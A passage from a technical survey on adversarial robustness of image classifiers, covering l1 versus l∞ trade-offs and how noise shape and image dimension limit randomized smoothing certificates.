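Tramèr and Boneh call their distribution much simpler than real data and do not claim that the theorem proves anything about photographs. Their hypothesis is that networks learn superficial statistics with some of the same properties. To test for a similar trade-off, they used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, and measured accuracy under attack on a thousand test images. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 4/255 in l∞ and 7.8 in l1, they found:

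| Training attacks | Accuracy, l∞ attacks | Accuracy, l1 attacks | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The stronger of the two for each image | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

A network trained only for l∞ is fragile in l1. But the network trained on both attacks lost only about five points of accuracy in l∞ and four in l1, staying far above the chance-level accuracy in the theorem. Nearly every image that withstood l1 attacks also withstood l∞ attacks. Letting the attacker mix the two kinds of change lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing would make no difference for a linear classifier, so the small drop is consistent with networks that are close to linear near the data.

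On MNIST the conflict was sharper, and Tramèr and Boneh traced part of it to the network's first layer. Training against l∞ attacks of radius 0.3 produced filters that respond only when a pixel rises above about 0.3. Most pixels in these images are black, and an l∞ attacker limited to changes of 0.3 cannot push them past that threshold, but an l1 or l2 attacker can push a few past it. The network classified 91.1% of digits correctly under l∞ attack but only 12.1% under l1 attack and 11.3% under l2 attack. Gradient-based attacks mostly failed to expose this weakness because the filters have no gradient below the threshold. The standard l2 gradient attack left accuracy at 78.1%, while an attack that uses only the network's decisions reduced it to 14.0%.

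In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper in 2019, one reviewer objected that the trade-off seemed weaker on CIFAR-10 and that some of the results might be artefacts of MNIST. The CIFAR-10 figures support this objection. Another reviewer pointed out that Ambra Demontis and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that a linear classifier designed to resist attacks in one norm is vulnerable in the dual norm.

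In 2022 Croce and Hein confirmed the fragility but found much of it reversible. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained for l∞ at the customary radii. It classified 48.1% of images correctly under l∞ attack and 59.8% under l2 attack, but only 7.7% under l1 attack. They then trained it for three more passes through the data, alternating between l1 and l∞ attacks. Accuracy under l1 attack rose to 48.7%, while accuracy under l∞ attack fell only to 44.3%. Most of the original weakness in l1 therefore came from the choice of attacks used in training, and only a small part from a conflict between the norms.

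## How the shape of the noise favours one norm in randomized smoothing

A classifier can be robust in l1 and fragile in l∞ because of where its boundary lies. A proof technique can also make the certificates strong in one norm and weak in another, without any change to the boundary. Randomized smoothing is the simplest case, because the norm in which its certificates are strong depends on one choice, the distribution of the noise.

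### From noisy copies to a radius

Smoothing certifies one image at a time. The usual procedure, which Yang and colleagues take over from Cohen and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Add noise to 64 copies of the image, run the base classifier on each and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run the base classifier on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first 64 would favour a class that won them by luck.
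3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the label probability ρ, the probability that the base classifier returns the candidate on a noisy copy. If the candidate wins 75.4% of the votes, ρ is at least 75.0% with 99.9% confidence.
4. Abstain if the bound is 50% or less.
5. Otherwise, turn the bound into a radius by assuming the worst base classifier that has this ρ.

The fourth step is stricter than it needs to be because it treats all the remaining votes as if they went to a single rival. If the candidate has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the general formula for Gaussian noise allows a radius of 0.58 times the noise's standard deviation, but the usual procedure abstains. The advantage of this simplification is that the procedure has to estimate only one probability.

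The votes must also include every noisy copy. Some systems discard copies on which the base classifier is unsure, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the standard radius can then be invalid. Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten and one class wins 90% of the rest. The proof relies on that class's share of all copies, which is 9%. In a one-dimensional example, the share among retained copies gives a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the calculated radius when they tested a confidence filter released by other researchers. Calculating the radius from shares of all copies makes it valid again.

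Rounding can also produce false certificates, as Voracek and Hein (2023) showed on CIFAR-10 in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Their corrected procedure runs at essentially the same speed and gave very similar certificates for the classifiers they tested.

### The worst base classifier

Let U be the set of inputs that the base classifier assigns to the winning class. Noise centred on the image x lands in U with probability ρ. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the noise is centred on x + δ and lands in U with some other probability. The certificate depends on U only through ρ, so it must hold even for the set with the same ρ that makes this new probability smallest.

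The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on statistical tests, identifies the worst set U. Each point z has a ratio, the density of the noise after the shift divided by its density before the shift. U contains the points with the lowest ratios, added in increasing order until their total probability before the shift reaches ρ.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value, the ratio is

exp((2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖2²) / (2σ²)).

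It depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift. The worst U is therefore everything on the near side of a flat surface at right angles to δ. Along any single direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian, so the surface must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(ρ) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The shift moves the centre of the noise towards the surface by ‖δ‖2, and the probability of landing in U falls to

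Φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − ‖δ‖2/σ).

The winning class keeps its majority as long as this probability is above one half, which gives

certified l2 radius = σΦ⁻¹(ρ).

With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.75, the radius is 0.5 × 0.674 = 0.34. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the result depends only on the Euclidean length of the shift, and Gaussian smoothing naturally gives an l2 certificate.

No one can prove a larger l2 radius from ρ and σ alone, because the prediction would change within it if the base classifier had this flat boundary. Proving a larger radius requires more information about the classifier, such as the local Lipschitz continuity used in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*.

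### Three kinds of noise against an l1 attacker

Yang and colleagues prove a similarly tight result for l1. It applies when the noise in each value is independent, symmetric and log-concave, which means that its density has a single peak and falls away at least exponentially. If F is the distribution function of the noise in one value, then

certified l1 radius = F⁻¹(ρ).

The formula does not include the number of input values. For a very small shift and a fixed base classifier, the loss of votes is a linear function of the shift. A linear function on the l1 diamond is largest at one of the tips, so the worst shift changes only one input value, and only the noise in that value matters. The flat surface from the Gaussian derivation is now perpendicular to one axis, at a distance of F⁻¹(ρ).

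The theorem recovers three earlier formulas: the one by Cohen and colleagues for Gaussian noise, one by Teng and colleagues for Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and long tails, and one by Lee and colleagues for uniform noise, which takes every value in a fixed range with equal probability. For a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, they give the following l1 radii:

| Noise | l1 radius | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.99 | All 100,000 votes |
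|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2√3 · σ(ρ − ½) | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(ρ) | 0.34 | 1.16 | 1.91 |
| Laplace | −(σ/√2) · ln(2(1 − ρ)) | 0.25 | 1.38 | 3.14 |

In the last column, every noisy copy gets the same label. Even then, 100,000 votes prove only that ρ is at least 99.993%, so the radii for Gaussian and Laplace noise remain finite.

The order reverses between ρ = 0.75 and ρ = 0.99 because the radius depends on different parts of the noise distribution at the two values. When ρ is just above one half, the surface lies close to the centre of the noise, and an attacker has to move it past only a little probability. This takes a longer shift when the noise is less dense near its centre. At σ = 0.5 the central density is 0.58 for uniform noise, 0.80 for Gaussian noise and 1.41 for Laplace noise, so uniform noise gives the largest radius.

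When ρ is close to 1, the surface lies far out in the tail of the noise. Laplace noise has the longest tail of the three and gives the largest l1 radius there. Uniform noise has no tail. With σ = 0.5 it never changes a value by more than 0.87, and no vote can certify a larger l1 radius than that. At equal σ, uniform noise gives the largest l1 radius up to a ρ of about 93%, Gaussian noise from there to about 95%, and Laplace noise above that.

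The comparison assumes that ρ is the same for all three. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) checked this on CIFAR-10 with a family of distributions that runs from Laplace to nearly uniform noise. At a fixed σ, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on ρ for images of median certified robustness.

### The same two noises in l2 and l∞

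At ρ = 0.75, uniform noise certifies a 28% larger l1 radius than Gaussian noise. In the other two norms it does far worse. Kumar and colleagues prove, by comparing two overlapping cubes, that uniform noise cannot certify an lp radius of 2√3 · σ/d^(1 − 1/p) or more, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. With σ = 0.5 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the comparison is as follows:

| Norm | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
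|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| l2 | below 0.031 | 0.34 |
| l∞ | below 0.14/255 | 1.55/255 |

These limits hold for every ρ. At ρ = 0.75, an exact formula from Yang and colleagues gives uniform noise an l∞ radius of only 0.041/255, and the same reasoning gives an l2 radius of about 0.009. The Gaussian radius is about 37 times as large in both norms.

The difference comes from how a shift affects each noise distribution. Uniform noise fills a cube around the image, with sides of length 2λ, where λ is √3 · σ. Moving one value by a small ε pushes a share ε/(2λ) of the cube outside its old position. Moving all d values by ε pushes out nearly d times as much. The lost overlap grows with the sum of the changes, which is the l1 length, so many tiny changes are as damaging as one large change with the same total. Under Gaussian noise, the lost overlap depends on the Euclidean length, to which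 tiny changes add little.

Uniform smoothing therefore gives an almost purely l1 certificate. Converting its l1 radius of 0.43 by the general inequalities gives 0.008 in l2 and 0.036/255 in l∞. These are not much below the exact values, so almost all of the weakness is already present in the l2 and l∞ certificates computed directly.

These radii are small because they allow for the worst case, in which the base classifier gives a different answer everywhere outside the original cube. No noisy copy lands outside the cube, so the votes contain no evidence about inputs there. A trained network is unlikely to change its answer exactly at the edge of the noise, so the small radii do not mean that the smoothed classifier is fragile.

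For a linear classifier, we can compute exactly how far a certificate falls short of the true distance to the boundary. Classifier A, the linear classifier that weights all 3,072 values equally, has true distances of 1 in l2 and 4.6/255 in l∞. Smoothing with symmetric noise does not change a linear classifier's answers, so these distances are the same under uniform and Gaussian noise. With σ = 0.5, the label probability ρ is about 97.7% with both kinds of noise. The Gaussian certificates equal the true distances, while the uniform certificates are only 0.020 in l2 and 0.09/255 in l∞. The classifier, its boundary and its label probability are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the proof.

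### Wulff crystals

Yang and colleagues asked which shape of noise is best for a given norm. They took their answer from crystal physics, where George Wulff argued in 1901 that a crystal takes the shape with the least surface energy for its volume.

Two pixels are enough to show the connection. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over a shape with an area of 1. A small shift pushes part of the shape outside its old position, and the share that leaves is roughly proportional to the length of the shift. For the worst direction in each norm, the share lost per unit of length is:

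| Shape of the noise | l1 attacker | l2 attacker | l∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Circle | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Smaller numbers are better. The square is best against l1 because an l1 attacker does the most damage along the axes, and the square's sides are at right angles to them. The circle is best against l2 and the diamond against l∞. Noise shaped like the attacker's ball would be the wrong choice for l1 and l∞.

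In any dimension, the best shape for noise spread evenly over a region of fixed volume is the norm's Wulff crystal, which is a cube for l1 and a sphere for l2. For l∞ it is the set of points reached by adding segments in every direction of the form (±1, …, ±1). In three dimensions this is a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces. In higher dimensions it is a polytope so complex that sampling noise from it is hard. However, a sphere approximates it to within a constant ratio and gets closer to the optimum as the dimension grows, while the cube and the diamond do not. The practical recommendation for photographs is therefore a cube for l1 and a sphere for both l2 and l∞.

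The theorem extends to noise whose density varies. The regions where the density exceeds a given value are spherical for Gaussian noise and diamond-shaped for Laplace noise. Among well-behaved symmetric distributions whose regions have the same volumes, the best has regions shaped like the Wulff crystal.

The theorem identifies the best noise only when ρ is just above one half, which means for images that the smoothed classifier barely gets right. At ρ = 0.99, where the majority is large, Laplace noise certifies a larger l1 radius than uniform noise with the same σ, even though the Laplace noise's regions are diamonds.

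Letting the noise extend beyond the cube does not remove this limitation. Yang and colleagues also derived the l1 radius for noise whose density decays exponentially with the largest change to any one coordinate, so its level sets are cubes but it has no outer limit. For CIFAR-10 images, at the same σ, this radius is within 0.1% of the radius for uniform noise for every ρ above one half, because in thousands of dimensions nearly all of the noise lies close to the surface of one cube.

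### Yang and colleagues' experiments

The theorem does not determine which noise does best on real test sets, where ρ varies from image to image. Yang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet. For each kind of noise, they trained networks on noisy images at a range of σ values. They certified every network with 100,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.1%, then reported the highest certified accuracy at each radius, so figures at different radii can come from different values of σ.

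For l1, they compared uniform noise with Laplace noise, which had given the best earlier results. Some of the uniform networks also had stability training, which penalises a network for changing its output when noise is added to its input. The certified accuracies were:

| Test set and noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | Radius 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
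| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

Comparing the Laplace and plain uniform rows isolates the effect of the noise, since both use the same kind of training. At radius 1.0, uniform noise is 9 points ahead on ImageNet and 20 points ahead on CIFAR-10. Other kinds of noise with cubical regions matched uniform noise but did not exceed it, as expected from their nearly identical radii. Uniform noise also did much better than Gaussian noise.

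Uniform noise leads even at radius 4.0, although its formula favours modest majorities. This is probably because certifying large radii takes a σ so high that large majorities become rare. Levine and Feizi (2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, and their best plain uniform network at radius 2.0 used σ = 1.75. At that σ, certifying the radius takes a ρ of 83% with uniform noise, 87% with Gaussian noise and 90% with Laplace noise. If the shape of the noise hardly affects ρ, more images will pass the threshold for uniform noise, because it is the lowest.

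The experimental design may favour uniform noise. The paper describes the same range of σ for every distribution, but the networks that Yang and colleagues released go up to σ = 3.5 for uniform noise and only 1.25 for Gaussian and Laplace noise. If the published Laplace figures come from the narrower range, they may be somewhat too low at the largest radii. This is unlikely to explain the gap at radius 1.0, because the best uniform network there in Levine and Feizi's repetition used σ = 1.0, which is within the range released for all three distributions.

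In l2, several distributions with spherical regions performed about as well as Gaussian noise, but none surpassed it. In l∞, spherical noise did better than cubical or diamond-shaped noise. Both results agree with the theory. Cubical noise is therefore the wrong choice for l∞, although it was clearly the best in l1. Even with spherical noise, the certified l∞ radii are small and shrink as images get larger.

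### Splitting instead of adding

Since 2020, researchers have improved l1 certificates mainly by changing how they add noise to the image. Levine and Feizi observed that very wide uniform noise makes most noisy pixel values uninformative. At σ = 3.5, a pixel value between 0 and 1 receives noise between −6.06 and 6.06. Whatever the original value, the noisy value has a 92% chance of falling between −5.06 and 6.06, and is evenly distributed within that range. A noisy value in that range therefore carries no information about the image, and the network must learn to ignore the entire range.

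Their method splits the range of pixel values instead. For each pixel value it draws a random split point between 0 and 2λ. If the split point falls between 0 and 1, it divides that interval in two, and the method replaces the pixel value by the midpoint of the part that contains it. If the split point is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5. All the uninformative cases now look alike, so the network has only one number to ignore. (When λ is below 0.5, the method uses several evenly spaced splits.)

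A pixel receives different midpoints in the original and altered images only if the split point falls between its two values. For a change of δi, this happens with probability |δi|/(2λ). The probability that at least one pixel differs is at most the sum of these terms, ‖δ‖1/(2λ). No class's share of the votes can change by more than that, so the winning class stays the same within an l1 radius of λ times its lead over the runner-up. With two classes, this is the same radius as for uniform noise.

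Adding up the probabilities is valid even if the split points depend on each other, so Levine and Feizi derive all the split points from a single random number, with a fixed offset for each pixel. Image files store only 256 levels of brightness, so this number needs to take only 2λ × 255 values, about 3,090 at σ = 3.5. The method can try every value and calculate the vote exactly. The certificate then has no failure probability, and an image can be certified even if its winning class has less than half the votes.

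This shortcut does not work with additive uniform noise. Suppose a base classifier checks whether one pixel is brighter than another by more than 0.4. If both pixels receive the same noise, it cancels out of the comparison. Changing the two pixels from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), an l1 distance of 0.4, then takes the vote from 100% to 0%. The certificate for independent noise with λ = 0.5 would have limited the change to 40 percentage points.

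On CIFAR-10, with the better of standard and stability training for each method, Levine and Feizi report these certified accuracies:

| l1 radius | Additive uniform noise | Deterministic splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| 2.0 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| 3.0 | 38.6% | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

To find out where the gain came from, they also tested a version with independent random splits. At moderate noise it did about as well as additive noise, so most of the gain there came from calculating the vote exactly. At high noise, random splitting already did much better than additive noise, which suggests that the gain there came from the clearer images. Certification with the exact vote was also faster, taking 0.41 seconds per image at σ = 3.5, compared with 13.44 seconds for additive noise.

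### Pixel limits and recent l1 results

The tight l1 formula allows an attacker to push pixel values below 0 or above 1, although no valid image contains such values. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, derived formulas that use these limits. They report significant improvements in certified l1 robustness without retraining the classifier or changing the noise.

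Using the limits on pixel values can substantially increase the certified l1 radius. For valid images, they give the simple bound ‖δ‖2² ≤ ‖δ‖1, which turns an l2 radius above 1 into an l1 radius equal to its square. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and a unanimous vote, this raises the l1 radius from 1.91 to 3.63, above the 3.14 that Laplace noise certifies without using the limits.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher certified accuracies for l1. At radius 1.0 they are 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, and at radius 3.0 they are 81.0% and 49.9%. All of these results are for uniform noise, with networks that had never been trained on noisy images.

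These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the method runs the network once instead of counting votes on noisy images. It approximates the network's response to noise by a linear function, builds a simplified probability distribution over the classes and draws 100,000 samples from it. The confidence bound covers the sampling error, but not the approximation error. Lin and colleagues prove that part of the approximation error is small when the noise has little effect on the network's scores, but their bound contains an unspecified constant that is not included in the radius. They also acknowledge that their theory assumes Gaussian noise, which supports l2 certificates but not l1.

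Their own baselines suggest that the approximation is poor. When they counted real votes under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, networks trained without noise had a certified accuracy of 10.2% at l1 radius 0.5, about the same as random guessing. They report 86.1% at the same radius for the new method, also without noise training. A network that misclassifies most real noisy images cannot have the large label probabilities that such radii require. Until someone bounds the approximation error, these results are estimates rather than certificates.

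## Why smoothing weakens against l∞ changes as the dimension grows

Under Gaussian noise, the certified l2 radius σΦ⁻¹(ρ) does not depend on the number of input values d. The l∞ radius is the l2 radius divided by √d, so it shrinks as images get larger. With a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 and a label probability of ρ = 0.99, the l2 radius is 1.16. The l∞ radius is then 5.4/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 0.8/255, less than one brightness step, for a photograph with 150,528 values.

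In 2020, three research groups independently proved limits on how much a better proof or a different kind of noise could reduce the loss from dividing by √d.

### A classifier that adds up the pixels

The simplest of these proofs is by Kumar and colleagues. They assume that the d noise values are independent draws from one symmetric distribution with mean zero, standard deviation σ and continuous support. They then construct a base classifier that is as fragile as its label probability allows. With two classes, the argument has four steps:

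1. The base classifier adds up all d values of its input. It returns class one if the total is less than s above the total of the original image, and class two otherwise.
2. Noise changes the total by S, the sum of d independent draws. Positive and negative draws mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of S is only σ√d.
3. Set s so that S stays below it with probability ρ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, gives s ≤ σ√d / √(2(1 − ρ)).
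4. An attacker now raises every value by ε. These changes do not cancel, so the total rises by εd. Once εd exceeds s, class two has the majority.

The attacker's change has an l∞ length of ε and an lp length of ε·d^(1/p). No certificate that relies only on ρ can therefore exceed

lp radius ≤ σ / √(2(1 − ρ)) · 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

For p = 2, the limit does not depend on the dimension d. For any larger p, it falls as d grows, and for l∞ it falls as 1/√d. For p below 2, it rises with d and rules out nothing of interest.

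Chebyshev's inequality is crude because it must hold for every distribution. The sum of thousands of independent draws is usually very close to normal, which makes s about σ√d · Φ⁻¹(ρ) and the l∞ limit about σΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d, exactly the radius that Gaussian smoothing certifies. For Laplace noise on a CIFAR-10 image at ρ = 0.99, the limit differs from this approximation by about 0.01%, so no proof could give Laplace noise an l∞ radius noticeably above 5.4/255. For Gaussian noise the sum is exactly normal, so the converted l∞ radius is also the best native one, and conversion does not cause the factor of √d.

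The pixel-adding classifier has the same flat boundary as classifier A, the linear classifier that weights all values equally. It really is fragile in l∞. A trained network with the same ρ may be much more robust, but ρ alone is not enough to establish this.

Kumar and colleagues also derive a limit for generalised Gaussian noise, the family that runs from Laplace to nearly uniform noise. With two classes, the limit in l∞ is 4σ√(ln(1/(1 − ρ)))/√d, provided ρ is not within e^(−d/4) of 1. It is tighter than the Chebyshev limit for large majorities. At ρ = 99.993%, the highest value that can be established from 100,000 unanimous votes, it is 3.3 times the Gaussian radius, while the Chebyshev limit is 22 times that radius.

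These limits do not rule out a noise distribution that makes ρ itself larger. However, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on ρ in the CIFAR-10 experiment, which is evidence against this possibility.

### Noise confined to a cube or a diamond

Uniform noise does worse than this general limit. As the comparison of overlapping cubes showed, its certified l∞ radius always stays below 2√3 · σ/d, which falls as 1/d rather than 1/√d. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99, the results are:

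| l∞ radius | 3,072 values | 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, certified | 5.4/255 | 0.8/255 |
| Any independent noise, Chebyshev limit | 16/255 | 2.3/255 |
| Uniform noise on a cube, limit | 0.14/255 | 0.003/255 |

Kumar and colleagues consider noise spread evenly over an l1 ball of radius b and shift one input value by ε. The overlap of the old and new balls fits inside an l1 ball of radius b − ε/2, so it contains at most a share (1 − ε/(2b))^d of the noise. This share drops below one half before ε reaches 2b/d, so no certificate can reach that radius. Because only one value changes, the shift has the same length in all three norms, and the limit applies to l1 and l2 as well as l∞.

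This result appears the harshest of all because it keeps b fixed while d grows, which shrinks the noise in each pixel. The standard deviation of each value is about √2 · b/d, so at a fixed σ the limit is about 1.41σ in any dimension. For σ = 0.5, that is an l∞ radius of 180/255. The pixel-adding classifier gives a much tighter l∞ limit, which also applies to this noise because the proof only requires the noise values to be uncorrelated, not independent.

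### How wide the noise must be

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify l∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) instead fix the radius and ask how much noise it requires. Their theorem covers any noise distribution, including those whose values depend on each other, as long as the distribution is the same for every image. The certificate must hold for every base classifier whose winning class leads the runner-up by more than δ.

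Such a certificate is possible only if no shift of the noise within the radius changes the probability of any set of points by more than δ. If some set's probability changed by more, a base classifier could use that set to distinguish the shifted noise from the original, and its vote would change too much.

In one direction, this condition forces the noise to spread out. If a shift of length L is that hard to detect, no interval of length L can contain more than δ of the probability. The noise must then occupy at least 1/δ such intervals. The l∞ ball contains very long shifts, towards its corners, and Blum and colleagues construct at least d/2 of them at right angles to each other, each with an l2 length of at least ε√(d/2). The noise has to be wide in all these directions at once. Adding the squared widths by Pythagoras' theorem gives, for l∞,

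average squared noise per value ≥ (ε²d/800) · (1 − δ)/δ².

The variance therefore grows in proportion to d, and a designer cannot confine the extra noise to a few pixels. Removing the noisiest pixel leaves a distribution that must satisfy the same kind of bound, and repeating this step shows that at least 99% of the pixels need noise whose variance grows at this rate.

The constant 800 is far from tight, and Blum and colleagues did not try to improve it. For an l∞ radius of 8/255 and a lead of one half (ρ = 0.75 with two classes), the theorem requires a noise level of 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on a large photograph, whereas Gaussian noise actually needs σ = 2.6 and σ = 18. The theorem shows how fast the required noise grows with dimension, but not how much noise a particular image size needs.

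For images of one size, Gaussian noise certifies any l∞ radius if σ is large enough, even though it is not heavy-tailed, meaning that its very large values are exponentially rare. Blum and colleagues' further conclusion that independent noise must be heavy-tailed is therefore too strong for a fixed image size. Heavy tails also wouldn't be enough to make one distribution work for images of every size. Each of the d noisy values gives a little evidence of whether an attacker has shifted it, and with enough independent values a base classifier can detect the shift almost perfectly. The noise therefore has to become wider as d grows, whether or not it is heavy-tailed.

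### A limit for every scheme that uses only ρ

Neither result so far shows that wide noise must ruin accuracy. Yang and colleagues make this criticism of Blum and colleagues, and their own theorem includes a condition on accuracy. It also lets the noise vary freely from one image to another, so the scheme may tailor its noise to each input. For two classes, they call a scheme useful if it satisfies two conditions:

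- **Robustness.** If any base classifier has a label probability of at least ½ + s at an image, its winning class keeps at least half the votes at every image within distance r.
- **Accuracy.** For any two images at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least t between them.

If s/t is below a certain constant, the radius r is at most of order 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p above 2, which becomes 1/√d in l∞. Gaussian noise achieves this limit up to a constant factor. For l1 and l2, the theorem gives a limit that does not depend on d, so it also rules out certified radii that grow with the size of the image.

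The proof treats smoothing as a map that assigns a noise distribution to each image. These distributions must be similar for nearby images, so that the classifier is robust, and distinguishable for distant images, so that it is accurate. Cotype, a classical property of normed spaces, limits how well any such map can preserve distances. For l∞, the unavoidable distortion is of order √d.

The theorem's constants are unspecified, and its restriction on s/t means that it may not apply to majorities as large as ρ = 0.99. It also covers only two classes. But Yang and colleagues point out that current methods for many classes use only the two most likely ones and bound each separately, so the limit applies to them as well. A method that made better use of the other classes might avoid the limit.

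Yang and colleagues call the accuracy condition very mild, because if it fails, no statistical test can separate the two images after smoothing. But in l∞, two photographs are at distance 1 if a single pixel value is black in one and white in the other. The condition requires a scheme to preserve even this difference, which is usually irrelevant to classifying the image.

Gaussian noise with σ = 5.2 is enough to certify 8/255 on a photograph with 150,528 values at ρ = 0.99. With this noise, if two known photographs differ by 1 in a single value, an ideal classifier can tell their noisy copies apart only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. If they differ by 0.1 in every value, it succeeds 99.99% of the time. Noise that fails the accuracy condition could therefore still preserve large-scale differences between photographs. Experiments are needed to determine whether it preserves enough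 to recognise their contents.

### Whether larger images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues argued in 2019 that larger images should tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels share much of their information. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise while keeping most of the picture. An image with twice the width and height should then tolerate twice the σ at about the same ρ. Since √d also doubles, the l∞ radius would stay the same.

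Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images at three sizes, with a separate network for each size and noise level. At σ = 0.12, the larger images had such high label probabilities that their certified radii were larger even for p above 2. The highest σ at which the median image still had a certificate is a rough measure of how much noise each size tolerates. It was 0.12 at 8 by 8 pixels, 0.25 at 16 by 16 and 0.5 at 32 by 32. It doubled each time the width doubled, as the argument predicts, although the only levels tested were 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

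These were copies of the same images, with the same ten classes. Larger photographs usually come with harder tasks that depend on fine detail. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the median l2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, so the l∞ radius fell almost as fast as 1/√d.

That comparison could not have shown the full benefit of larger images, because it kept σ fixed. With 100,000 votes, no image can have a certified l2 radius above 3.81σ, or 0.95 at this noise level, even if it could tolerate much more noise. Results are more informative when researchers chose σ for each radius. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet photographs at an l2 radius of 3, which is an l∞ radius of 2.0/255. On CIFAR-10, the best converted result that Zhang and colleagues found at 2/255 was 62.6%. The networks differed in training, and ImageNet has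 a hundred times as many classes, so dimension does not explain the whole gap. Still, the extra pixels did not make up for the harder task.

Even on CIFAR-10, certifying a small l∞ radius requires a near-unanimous vote when the noise is low. Blum and colleagues trained networks to certify an l∞ radius of 2/255 with σ = 0.12. This means certifying an l2 radius of 0.435, which requires a ρ of at least 99.985%. They argued from this experiment that it would be hard to certify 70% of the images with smoothing, even at this radius.

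### What the direction of the gradient reveals

All the limits apply to certificates that use only ρ, so the right kind of additional information about the base classifier could improve on them. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so rotating the base classifier's boundary around the image leaves ρ unchanged. ρ alone therefore can't be used to tell whether the boundary faces a corner of the l∞ ball, where the attacker has the longest reach, or one of its flat sides. So the certified region has to be a sphere, and the largest l∞ ball inside a sphere has 1/√d of the sphere's radius.

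The same reasoning applies to any measurement that is unaffected by rotation, such as a Lipschitz constant in l2. Using such a measurement may enlarge the certified region, but the region is still a sphere. A method can avoid the factor √d only if the sphere's radius grows with √d or the method uses information about direction.

In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) estimate both ρ and the gradient of the winning class's vote share, which measures how fast the share changes as the image moves in each direction. The certificate has to hold only for base classifiers that match both measurements. This excludes many of the worst cases, so the certified region is larger. It extends farthest in the direction in which the vote share rises and least in the opposite direction.

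Because the region is convex, an l∞ ball lies inside it if all the ball's corners do. The worst-case corner is the one that points most directly against the gradient. The certificate can check this corner using only the gradient's l1 and l2 norms. If the l1 norm is small relative to the l2 norm, the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels, and no corner points directly against it.

For a linear classifier with two classes, exact values of ρ and the gradient are enough to recover the true boundary, so the certificate equals the true distance in every norm. For Classifier B, which depends on one pixel value, this raises the l∞ certificate from 0.018 to 1 when the margin is 1. Classifier A gains nothing, because its boundary faces a corner. For weights that point in a random direction, the high-dimensional limits of Franceschi and colleagues imply a gain of only about 25%. Large gains therefore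 depend on gradients that concentrate on few pixels.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the vote share under Gaussian noise is so smooth that all its derivatives at one image determine it everywhere. A certificate that used all of them would in principle be exact whenever the winning class has more than half the votes. The impossibility theorems therefore cannot extend to every method that uses derivatives. But the derivatives are hard to measure because there are so many of them. For a CIFAR-10 image, there are about 4.7 million different second derivatives alone.

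Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that computing the whole gradient, even though it contains only first derivatives, would take 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion of an ImageNet photograph. They found efficient estimators for the gradient's l2 and l∞ norms, which are enough for l1 and l2 certificates. But l∞ certificates need its l1 norm, and the error in estimating that still grows in proportion to d. They concede that in practice the l∞ radius is therefore still the l2 radius divided by √d.

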